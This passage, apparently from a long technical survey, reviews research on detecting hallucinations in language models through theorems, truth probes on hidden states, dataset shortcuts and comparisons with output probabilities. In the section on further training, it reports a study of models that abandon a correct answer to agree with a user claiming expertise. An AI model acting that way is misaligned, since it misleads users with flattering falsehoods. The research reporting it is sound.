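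They exempt data sets in which people have labeled whether one sentence follows from another, because such labels go beyond form. Developers train some sentence encoders on these labels. But the labels describe how two sentences are related, so they can teach an encoder that "Sydney" and "Canberra" are incompatible answers without showing which is right.

A second argument is that plausible falsehoods are statistically unavoidable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can do this task by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a threshold, set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The researchers then prove this bound:

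rate of written errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. If there are prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and |E| the smallest number of errors. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold: it is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce statements that the model would accept.

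For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of statements, at least 0.20 − 2/364 − δ of its answers will be wrong, or about 19.5% if δ is close to zero.

For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on how many of them appear only once in the training data. Let s be the number of such facts divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

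rate of written errors ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples, s = 0.2, and δ again near zero, the model gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. This extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers.

Both bounds concern how often a model writes errors, not how well a probe can detect them. If anything, the birthday errors should be among the easier ones to catch. A model that guesses the birthday of someone it has learned almost nothing about produces an unassociated hallucination, the kind Cheang and colleagues' probe detected well. The theorems assume error-free training data, so they don't cover misconceptions the model learned from its sources. Kalai and colleagues list that case as "garbage in, garbage out" and don't treat it formally.

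The third argument is about detection itself. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) describe a world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds that doesn't identify the real one. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after a finite number of steps, it settles permanently on the correct answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

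They prove that such a detector exists only if a learner could identify the real world from the same true statements. Earlier work had shown that few collections of worlds allow this. In one collection that does not, the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All of them are true in one world, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some n. Suppose the model produces every statement. If the detector answers that the model is always right, the true statements may have ended with the last one it received. If it answers that the model makes errors, the next true statement may prove it wrong. Some order of statements will keep the detector changing its answer forever.

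Karbasi and colleagues offer a different example, in which each world contains the multiples of one number. They are mistaken in calling it impossible, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the world. This error does not affect the theorem.

If the detector also sees false statements labeled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds. But the detector in the proof only waits for a labeled falsehood that the model would produce. It therefore offers no way to judge a statement that nobody has labeled, and there is no limit on how long it may take.

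Researchers train most truth probes on labeled errors, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. The result also depends on true statements never ruling out false ones. If the detector were eventually shown the true negation of every false statement, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", it would in effect have labels. Burns and colleagues' label-free method also uses the relation between a statement and its negation.

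### What a perfect predictor would reveal

On the other side, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that text can carry information about meaning because of how people choose what to say. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. They begin with imaginary speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe to be true. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

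p(xy) = p(xx)

which means that after x, the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x.

Suppose John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and a speaker can say only two sentences: x, "John has at least two cats", and y, "John has at least one cat". If he has one cat, the speaker can only say y. If he has two, the speaker says x or y with equal probability. Ignoring how texts end, p(xy) and p(xx) both equal ½ × ¼, or 0.125, so x entails y. But p(yx) is 0.125 while p(yy) is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼, or 0.625, so y does not entail x.

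Real people don't talk like this, so the paper proves a similar result for speakers who try to be informative and brief. With $ marking the end of a text, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The theorem requires a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly. Estimating them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences to test four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷, or some ten million times the training data of GPT-3, to test ten-word ones. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real models. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. They attribute this to redundancy in human writing, which the theory did not properly account for.

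This answers part of Bender and Koller's objection, because a relation between meanings can be recovered from text if its writers behave in certain ways. It doesn't show that a model can recognize errors, because "The capital of Australia is Sydney" entails "Australia has a capital" whether or not Sydney is the capital. The theorem also requires only that speakers believe what they say, so it holds even for a population that is wrong about Australia.

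### How tracking truth can improve prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues address the question more directly with the toy model mentioned earlier. They hypothesize that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

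Their evidence for the hypothesis is weak. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.09% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked this way 0.09% of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate. If an article correctly reports that a strike did not take place, the strike is still marked false.

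The toy data implement the hypothesis directly. Each example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "Australia Canberra Turkey Ankara". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random, as in "Australia Lima Turkey Oslo". A model that can't tell which kind of example it is reading must always give "Ankara" a probability of about ρ. One that has noticed that "Lima" is wrong can spread its prediction over all the cities. With many possible attributes, the average saving is

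H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

That is 1 bit if half the examples are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are, so the incentive is small but not zero when errors are rare.

The model computes the signal by comparison. After it has memorized that Australia goes with Canberra, it produces a vector for the expected attribute and subtracts the vector for the attribute it reads. The two vectors cancel if they match and leave a remainder otherwise. The model also compares the subject it reads with the subject that the attribute implies in a similar way.

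The leftover points in a different direction for each pair of cities, so a linear probe can't use it directly. But layer normalization then rescales the model's hidden state to a fixed length. A large leftover takes up more of that length and shrinks everything else, including components that are the same in every example. A probe can detect this shrinkage without encoding any capitals, so it is the kind of shared feature a general detector needs. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their model, a linear separation at the first attribute exists only with normalization.

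A simplified calculation shows what this could mean for "Sydney". It sets the shared component to 1 before rescaling and counts only the comparison between attributes. The middle column assumes the model's expectation is entirely Canberra. The last column goes beyond the paper and assumes the model has also learned a link with Sydney, so its expectation is 60% Canberra and 40% Sydney.

| Capital named for Australia | Shared component, expecting only Canberra | Shared component, expecting a mixture |
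|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sydney | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Lima | 0.58 | 0.63 |

In the mixed case, "Sydney" is much harder to tell from "Canberra" than "Lima" is. If the expectation were 40% Canberra and 60% Sydney, the first two values would swap and the probe would favor the wrong city. The same mechanism could produce a truth direction for most facts and a weak or reversed signal for associated hallucinations. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this, because they drew the wrong attributes at random. They say that "truth" in their model means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. This is consistent with how implanted false facts changed the readings of truth probes.

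Training confirmed that such a signal can develop. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer model memorized the pairs within about 1,000 batches of examples, but the linear encoding of truth appeared only after about 7,500. It also appeared with ρ at 0.999. When every example was correct, a fully trained model never developed it, presumably because there were no errors to learn from. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences about facts also memorized first and encoded truth later, but the researchers trained them on one kind of fact at a time and didn't check whether the encoding carried over to other kinds.

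Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for signs of the mechanism in Llama-3-8B. The correct answer to a factual prompt was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the hidden states along the truth direction tended to raise the correct answer's probability again. These results agree with the hypothesis, but a different mechanism could produce them too. The researchers themselves think it unlikely that a large model works exactly like their toy model.

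### Which results apply to which systems

Vec2Text is the only one of these results that directly tests sentence encoders. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem concerns the last token's state in a left-to-right model, so it doesn't cover an encoder that averages over all tokens. The incentive to track truth comes from predicting later text, which contrastive training doesn't require. This supports Marín's argument about the loss. But an encoder built from a language model could keep a truth signal that the language model had learned. None of the theorems settles whether contrastive training preserves or removes that signal.

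For models that generate text, injectivity guarantees that the hidden state contains the wrong detail, and the toy model gives a plausible reason why the state might also contain a sign that the detail is wrong. The bounds from Kalai and colleagues apply to base models, which are trained only to predict text. The theorems on detection and entailment don't describe any system in use, because the first assumes a detector with unlimited time and a model that takes no prompts, and the second assumes a perfect predictor.

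Chatbots are also trained further, which weakens some of these arguments. Bender and Koller assume a model is trained on form alone, which is no longer true once people rate its answers. Kalai and colleagues' bound weakens as calibration gets worse, and they reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. They also note that a system could avoid such errors entirely by answering from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know".

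Further training can also change the truth signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected this with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that works well on plain statements about capitals could therefore miss "Sydney" when a chatbot gives that answer to agree with a user who suggested it.

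## Whether classifiers read correctness or the wording of the answer

Even if training leaves information about correctness in a model's hidden states, a probe can score well without using it. Hidden states also reflect an answer's length and the words it contains, so if wrong answers in a data set differ from correct ones in either respect, a probe trained on that data will probably learn the difference. When researchers remove such cues, scores usually fall substantially but stay above chance.

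### Shortcuts in common data sets

Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences by swapping in a random value from the same table. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues point out that the resulting data contain sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would hardly ever write that, so a probe could label it false just because the text is improbable. A plausible wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, is a much harder case.

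Answer length is another cue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that two models' wrong answers to factual questions tended to be longer than their correct ones. The length of a single answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.64–0.73 on three sets of questions. Refusals may explain part of this result, because the researchers counted them as wrong. They also examined Eigenscore, a detector that compares the hidden states of several sampled answers. Its scores correlated with answer length at 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for the other, so it may measure little else. On TruthfulQA, however, the truthful answers are longer and more hedged, as Marín noted. A probe that relied on length could therefore do well on one kind of data and fail on the other.

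False answers written for a benchmark can give classifiers further cues besides incorrectness. *HaluEval* (2023) used an automatic two-step process to produce its 30,000 false samples. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions for probes on hidden states. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, reached 0.98 without hidden states, by measuring how closely an answer's wording matched the correct answer. They conclude that probes with similar scores on this benchmark are detecting wording. The comparison is imperfect because their measure uses the correct answer, which a detector normally doesn't have.

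Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested their probes on answers that the model wrote itself. One probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers and 0.62 on the model's own answers. They attribute the drop to the wording of the ready-made answers, but a model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect because the model gives them a high probability. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the paper reports 0.64 in another table for the same probe on the ready-made answers.

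Some controls remove little of a probe's signal. *Grounding Probes* (2026) examines a related failure, in which a source document doesn't support the answer. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881, when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a broader control, which reads the change in a model's state from one layer to the next instead of the state itself. Much of the information about wording stays the same between neighboring layers, so subtracting one state from the next removes it. When the researchers tried to reconstruct an answer's wording, they scored 0.086 using the state and 0.007 using the changes, where 1 is perfect. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions that mostly have four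 options, a probe on the state chose the correct answer 68.6% of the time, and a detector that used only the changes did so 62.2% of the time.

### False sentences that are as likely as true ones

Servedio and colleagues first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment. Their average for LLaMA2-7b at layer 16 was 82.8%, close to the original 83.0%. They then replaced the implausible false sentences with false sentences to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones.

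They measured likelihood by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) ]

The sum runs over the n tokens of the text. If the model gives every token a probability of ¼, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

To make a false sentence from a true one such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", they followed these steps:

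1. Put every other symbol in the table into the sentence and compute the perplexity of each version.
2. Drop the fact unless the true sentence is among the 10% with the lowest perplexity. This is meant to leave only facts the model has learned.
3. Keep the false versions whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true one.
4. Draw one of these at random, giving more weight to lower perplexity.

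The third step is strict enough that, if a ten-token sentence differs from the true one only in its last token, the wrong token must be at least 39% as likely as the right one (1.1⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.39). For tantalum, the false symbol was "Cs" in the original data and "Tm" in the new data.

The probes had the same design as Azaria and Mitchell's, and the researchers again tested them on a topic left out of their training. The table gives accuracy at the layer that did best on the original sentences, which was layer 16 for LLaMA2-7b and layer 20 for OPT-6.7b. "Matched" means the new sentences, and "retrained" means that the probes were trained on matched sentences as well as tested on them.

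| Topic | LLaMA2, original | LLaMA2, matched | LLaMA2, matched and retrained | OPT, original | OPT, matched | OPT, matched and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% | 81% | 73% | 75% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 80% | 72% | 62% | 61% |
| Elements | 70% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% | 62% | 51% | 48% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 83% | 82% | 75% | 76% |
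| Average | 83% | 74% | 77% | 72% | 65% | 64% |

The false sentences in the matched data often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that only detected improbable text would score about 50% or less. The LLaMA2 probe kept roughly three-quarters of its original margin above chance, and the OPT probe kept about two-thirds. Implausible sentences had inflated the early results, but most of that margin does not depend on them.

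The drop was largest for animals, where random swaps had produced absurd sentences like the one about the flying zebra. That figure is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, because only 116 matched sentences about animals remained for LLaMA2. The cities result is more precise because it uses 674 sentences. It is also the closest of the five to the Australian example, since each sentence places a city in a country.

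Still, a matched sentence isn't necessarily an associated hallucination. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave some values low perplexity whatever the subject was. So a false sentence could pass the filter because it names a common country, even if the model has learned no link between that country and the city. They also acknowledge perplexity is an imperfect guide to what a model has learned.

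### Sentences the model wrote itself

A template can't reproduce the mistakes a model makes in its own words. Servedio and colleagues therefore asked each model questions from TriviaQA, repeating each question ten times, and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers against the reference. They kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. Each question then had similar numbers of correct and wrong sentences, so a classifier couldn't use question difficulty as a cue.

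Many of the resulting errors stay on topic but get a detail wrong. When asked who was married to Guinevere, LLaMA2-7b wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Lancelot is her lover in the legend, so the wrong answer probably comes from a strong learned link between the two.

The researchers trained new probes on these sentences, on SQuAD 2.0, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, and on TruthfulQA. For TriviaQA, they held out one of 14 quiz websites at a time. The ranges below cover the five layers they tested and, for SQuAD, also the five subjects.

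| Source of the questions | LLaMA2-7b | OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, average of 14 websites | 56–59% | 56–58% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49–56% | 40–56% |
| TruthfulQA | 49–52% | 48–54% |

These results are far weaker than those for the matched sentences. The probes did slightly better than guessing on TriviaQA and mostly no better than guessing on the other two sets. Adjusting the threshold did not help. One probe gave "Roquefort cheese is made from cow's milk" a truth score of 0.85 and the correct version, with sheep's milk, 0.79. When the correct fact appeared in a different word order, its score dropped to 0.49.

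But a classifier can have low accuracy and still tend to score correct answers above wrong ones, which AUROC would show. Three of LLaMA2's sentences gave a year for South Korea's first Grand Prix motor race. The probe scored the correct year, 2010, at 0.31, and the wrong years 1999 and 1966 at 0.29 and 0.18. The order is right, but the probe counts as wrong about 2010 because the score is below 0.5. When Servedio and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's test on 245 sentences written by OPT, the last layer's accuracy was 64% and its AUROC was 0.77. A classifier with 59% accuracy on TriviaQA might likewise rank answers better than its accuracy suggests.

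This test is also unusually hard because its questions exclude everything the model reliably gets right and the errors it makes every time. The training set was small, with about 5,000 sentences for LLaMA2. The 59% is not far below the 64% that Gekhman and colleagues' probe reached on question-and-answer pairs whose wording didn't indicate whether the answer was correct.

### Asking whether "True" or "False" fits

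Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used a much larger set of model-written answers and tried to keep their probe from relying on the wording. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They made two copies of each answer, one followed by "True" and the other by "False". The probe reads the hidden state at this tag and predicts whether the tag fits the answer.

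| Answer | Tag | Does the tag fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ("Canberra") | "True" | Yes |
| Correct ("Canberra") | "False" | No |
| Wrong ("Sydney") | "True" | No |
| Wrong ("Sydney") | "False" | Yes |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four combinations of answer and tag. Each answer appears once with a tag that fits and once with a tag that doesn't, so neither the answer's length and style alone nor the tag alone predicts whether the two fit.

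The main probe is a small non-linear neural network with three hidden layers. The researchers compared it with an ordinary probe of the same design, which reads the end of the answer and predicts directly whether it is correct. They trained both on TriviaQA and tested them without retraining on HaluEval's questions and on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. The models wrote their own answers throughout, so the researchers did not use HaluEval's ready-made false answers. The linear probe in the table uses the Fisher direction.

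| Model | Questions | Tag, non-linear probe | Tag, linear probe | Ordinary non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
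| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

All of these AUROCs are significantly above chance but far below the 0.997 reported for HaluEval's ready-made answers. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better on TriviaQA, but the tag probe did better on both new sets of questions. We would expect this if the ordinary probe had learned cues specific to TriviaQA answers. But the two probes also read different tokens, so the new labels may not explain the whole difference. A fairer comparison would train both probes on the state at the tag.

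The control also has a gap, because length alone is useless in the balanced data but a probe could still combine it with the tag. Suppose 80% of wrong answers are long and 80% of correct ones are short. A probe could learn that "False" fits long answers and "True" fits short ones, and it would be right 80% of the time without any information about truth. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their non-linear probe might be combining cues in this way.

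A linear probe can't use this shortcut by itself, because it only adds up separate contributions from the length and the tag. It could use the shortcut only if the model had already combined the two, which seems less likely than the model computing whether "True" fits the preceding text. The linear scores, 0.56–0.71, are therefore the safer estimate of performance without wording cues.

On PopQA, the models often replied by asking which person or thing the question meant, and the automatic marking counted these replies as wrong. They made up 21.7% of Llama's answers, 15.6% of Qwen's and 4.0% of Gemma's. A request for clarification isn't a factual error, let alone a wrong detail in an on-topic answer. It is unclear whether these replies raised or lowered the scores.

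The researchers also tested whether the tag probe works on TriviaQA answers with no tag. Gemma's non-linear probe still scored 0.70, but Llama's and Qwen's were not significantly better than chance. In those two models, the signal the probe uses seems to become usable only after the model has read the tag. That could be because the tag triggers a check of the answer, or because the probe relies on a shortcut that depends on the tag.

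### Whether a linear probe is enough

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal, because their non-linear probe beat the linear one by 0.05–0.10 on TriviaQA. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that simple linear probes are enough. The question also matters for the idea of a truth direction, which assumes that true and false statements separate along a line.

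The mean shift is the average hidden state of the wrong answers minus that of the correct ones, which is Marks and Tegmark's truth direction with the sign reversed. Lee and colleagues measured how much it explains in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used ready-made answers from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues, with these average AUROCs:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
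| Fisher direction, with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression on the whole state | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

A small neural network scored within 0.002 of the 0.952 in every case, so using a non-linear probe did not help here. Twelve more complex designs did no better.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 to estimation error rather than to a signal with a complicated shape. The Fisher direction corrects for spread, which requires estimating how every pair of numbers in the hidden state varies together. A state of 4,000 numbers has about 8 million such quantities, and researchers usually estimate them from a few thousand answers. Shrinkage, which pulls these noisy estimates toward a simpler pattern, closed 73% of the gap while keeping the classifier linear.

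Removing the mean shift gives the correct and wrong answers the same average, so logistic regression can't tell them apart and its score drops to 0.499. Information about correctness could still remain in a non-linear form. In the earlier example with two countries and two capitals, the true and false statements had the same average on the first two numbers, yet those numbers determined which statements were true. The neural network's failure to gain anything is therefore better evidence for Lee and colleagues' view than the logistic regression result.

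Bhandari and colleagues tested the estimation argument. When they increased the training data for Llama's linear probe from 20,000 examples to 1.2 million, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.56 to 0.61, so poor estimation had lowered the probe's score. But with the full data, shrinkage raised AUROC by at most 0.01 for any model, and Llama's non-linear probe still scored higher, at 0.69.

That result doesn't settle the dispute, because the tag labels favor non-linear probes. Whether a tag fits depends on the combination of the tag and the answer's correctness. Even if a model encoded correctness linearly, a linear probe would fail on these labels unless the model had also compared the answer with the tag. Training both kinds of probe to predict correctness directly, on the same model-written answers, would distinguish between the two explanations.

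In a further experiment on Gemma, Bhandari and colleagues cut each hidden state from 2,304 numbers to its leading 32 directions and retrained the non-linear probe. The probe kept 82% of its lead over chance on TriviaQA but only 26% on PopQA, where it needed about 256 directions to match its performance on the full state. This suggests that a few directions can be enough for a probe to do well on familiar questions, but leave out much of the information it needs for unfamiliar ones.

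Lee and colleagues limit their claims to ready-made answers. They argue that the shift isn't just a matter of style, since length alone scored at most 0.61 on their data and removing its influence changed the probe's results by no more than 0.003. Moving hidden states along the shift also changed how often a model chose the truthful option on TruthfulQA. But correcting for length doesn't correct for vocabulary or hedging, and the model was again choosing among answers it hadn't written.

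In a small pilot in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote its own answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions and got 370 wrong. A probe had reached 0.943 on the benchmark's ready-made answers, but the mean shift computed from those answers scored 0.477 on the model's own, no better than guessing. The mean shift computed from the model's own answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction (cosine −0.095). Lee and colleagues conclude that detecting errors in freely written answers is a separate problem.

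## What hidden states add to the text and to the model's own probabilities

Even a probe that doesn't rely on wording may provide only information that is also available from the model's output probabilities, from another model given the same question, or from the difficulty of the question itself. Researchers tested each possibility in 2026. Hidden states often had some advantage over these sources, but it was usually much smaller than the probe's score alone would suggest.

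### The margin between YES and NO

Villuri and colleagues gave models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They used 600 arguments built on 30 logical structures, and made an invalid copy of each conclusion with a single edit, usually reversing its meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so it was right half the time. But a linear probe on its hidden states, trained on 29 structures and tested on the one left out, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

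Most of that information also reached the model's output. The output margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, every margin was above zero, so it always answered YES. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.4. Both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, but the model accepts all four. With a threshold of 2.9 instead of 0, it would judge all four correctly.

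Villuri and colleagues measure this problem as an offset:

offset = average margin / standard deviation of the margins

For Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold. Choosing a new threshold on 29 structures and applying it to the remaining one raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 82%. The examples reduced this offset to 0.01 and left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged.

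| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy if it can only choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's free answers were worse than the middle one's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over the margin almost disappeared as the models grew, and the confidence interval for that lead at 8B runs from 0.000 to 0.019. Some of the lead may also come from training the probe on labeled examples, which the margin doesn't require. Still, the probe gave the correct verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged.

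The 0.964 also overstates how well the probe checks conclusions against premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the conclusion alone still scored 0.817, because an altered sentence often sounds less plausible. The premises helped most clearly when an edit swapped the roles of two things in a sentence without changing its words, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. Across all 73 altered conclusions that reused the words of the valid one, it scored about 0.90. Scores were lowest, at 0.76–0.81, for edits that replaced one name with another, which most resemble replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney".

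Sentence embeddings did much worse on this task. A classifier on vectors from a frozen text encoder scored 0.642, below the 0.759 from measuring how many words the conclusion shared with the premises. The model's hidden states evidently contained the result of comparing the conclusion with the premises, which a general-purpose encoder is unlikely to compute.

A second task removed plausibility as a clue. The model judged a statement about where an ant ends up after several moves on a grid. Each wrong position was the correct position for another ant, so the statement alone did not show whether it was true. On paths of two or three moves, Qwen3-0.6B's margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This lead of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task and is probably the paper's best evidence that the hidden states contain information the margin misses. On paths of four to six moves, both scores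 were close to chance (0.538 and 0.581), presumably because the model had not computed the answer.

Both tasks put everything the model needs in the prompt. To judge "Sydney", however, a model must recall a fact, and a strong link with the wrong city could distort the YES–NO margin as well as the answer. For associated hallucinations, Cheang and colleagues' probe scored 0.69, while the model's probability of writing the answer scored 0.49. They did not compare the probe with a YES–NO margin, so the result doesn't show how well asking the model directly would detect these errors.

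Broader evidence suggests that output probabilities contain much of the information that probes detect. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. Output-based methods could not recover the remaining signal, and how much remained depended on a model's architecture and training.

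A study can miss this overlap if it compares hidden states only with what a model writes. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models on hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. The linear models usually needed only a few dozen labeled examples, and some needed none for the statistic they were estimating. But a written answer gives only one of the many possible numbers that the model's probabilities cover.

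### Everything the output offers at once

In Villuri and colleagues' first experiment, models wrote the conclusions themselves. The researchers compared probes against ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness. With labels from keyword matching, the features had an AUROC of 0.870 in a transfer test and the probe had 0.856. With labels from two stronger language models acting as judges, the features had a larger lead in the 4B model, 0.947 to 0.818. Combining the features and the probe did not improve the result.

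The ten features were useful here because these small models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone can see. The same features would probably be of little use for finding a wrong detail in an on-topic answer, because an error like "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a complete sentence.

The labeling method also mattered. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5%. Since keyword labels depend on the wording, any classifier that uses the wording will predict them quite well, whether or not it detects errors.

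Li and colleagues built a much fuller baseline from five sources: which answer the model gave, its length and format, its wording, the prompt, and a group of probability measures that included agreement among repeated answers. They fitted a classifier to each source and another to combine the scores. They then added a score from a probe on hidden states and measured the change.

Both tasks were about cybersecurity. In the recall task, the model read descriptions of attack techniques or software weaknesses and named their catalog codes. The other task had multiple-choice questions. For that task, the baseline in this table also includes the full text of the model's response.

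| Task | Model | Text and probabilities | Hidden states alone | Everything | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states alone performed best in the recall task, but this was also where they added least to the text and the model's own probabilities. The task provides little evidence about within-frame errors, because Li and colleagues marked an answer wrong only if it contained a code that doesn't exist. A real code for the wrong technique counted as correct. The same codes could also appear in both the training and test data, which helps explain why Qwen's baseline reached an AUROC of 0.983 from the codes alone.

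The multiple-choice task is closer to the Australian example, because a wrong choice is still an on-topic answer. On this task, the gain from adding hidden states was modest, about 0.03–0.04, but clearly above zero. The gain was larger when the baseline was less complete. It rose from 0.039 to 0.060 when the baseline included the text of the option Llama chose but not its explanation. Leaving out the probabilities and repeated answers also increased the gain, but made the combined detector worse.

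Even a gain of 0.039 may overstate what the hidden states add to the text. The baseline represented text by counts of words and character sequences, and a language model reading the same response might extract more from it. However, a better choice of hidden states could raise the gain, since the probe read only one layer, at the position of the answer letter. Li and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier on Qwen's states, and none beat the simple linear one on this task.

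### Another model's hidden states

A test of whether a model has private information about its own errors can use other models' hidden states as a baseline, as well as the model's own output. *Masked by Consensus* compares a model's hidden states with those of other models. The researchers gave the same questions to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and to an encoder of similar size, then trained a probe on each system's vectors to predict whether one of the three, say Llama, would answer correctly.

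The probes use only the end of the question as input, so they can be used to predict that Llama is likely to get Australia's capital wrong, but not to check whether a particular answer gives "Sydney" or "Canberra".

On factual questions, Llama's and Qwen's own hidden states predicted their success no better than another model's states did. Gemma's own states had a small advantage in predicting its success, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so they may represent questions better. The encoder predicted success almost as well as the models' own states on factual questions and equally well in mathematics. A sentence embedding of a question can therefore contain a good deal of information about whether a model will answer correctly, even if it contains little about the answer itself.

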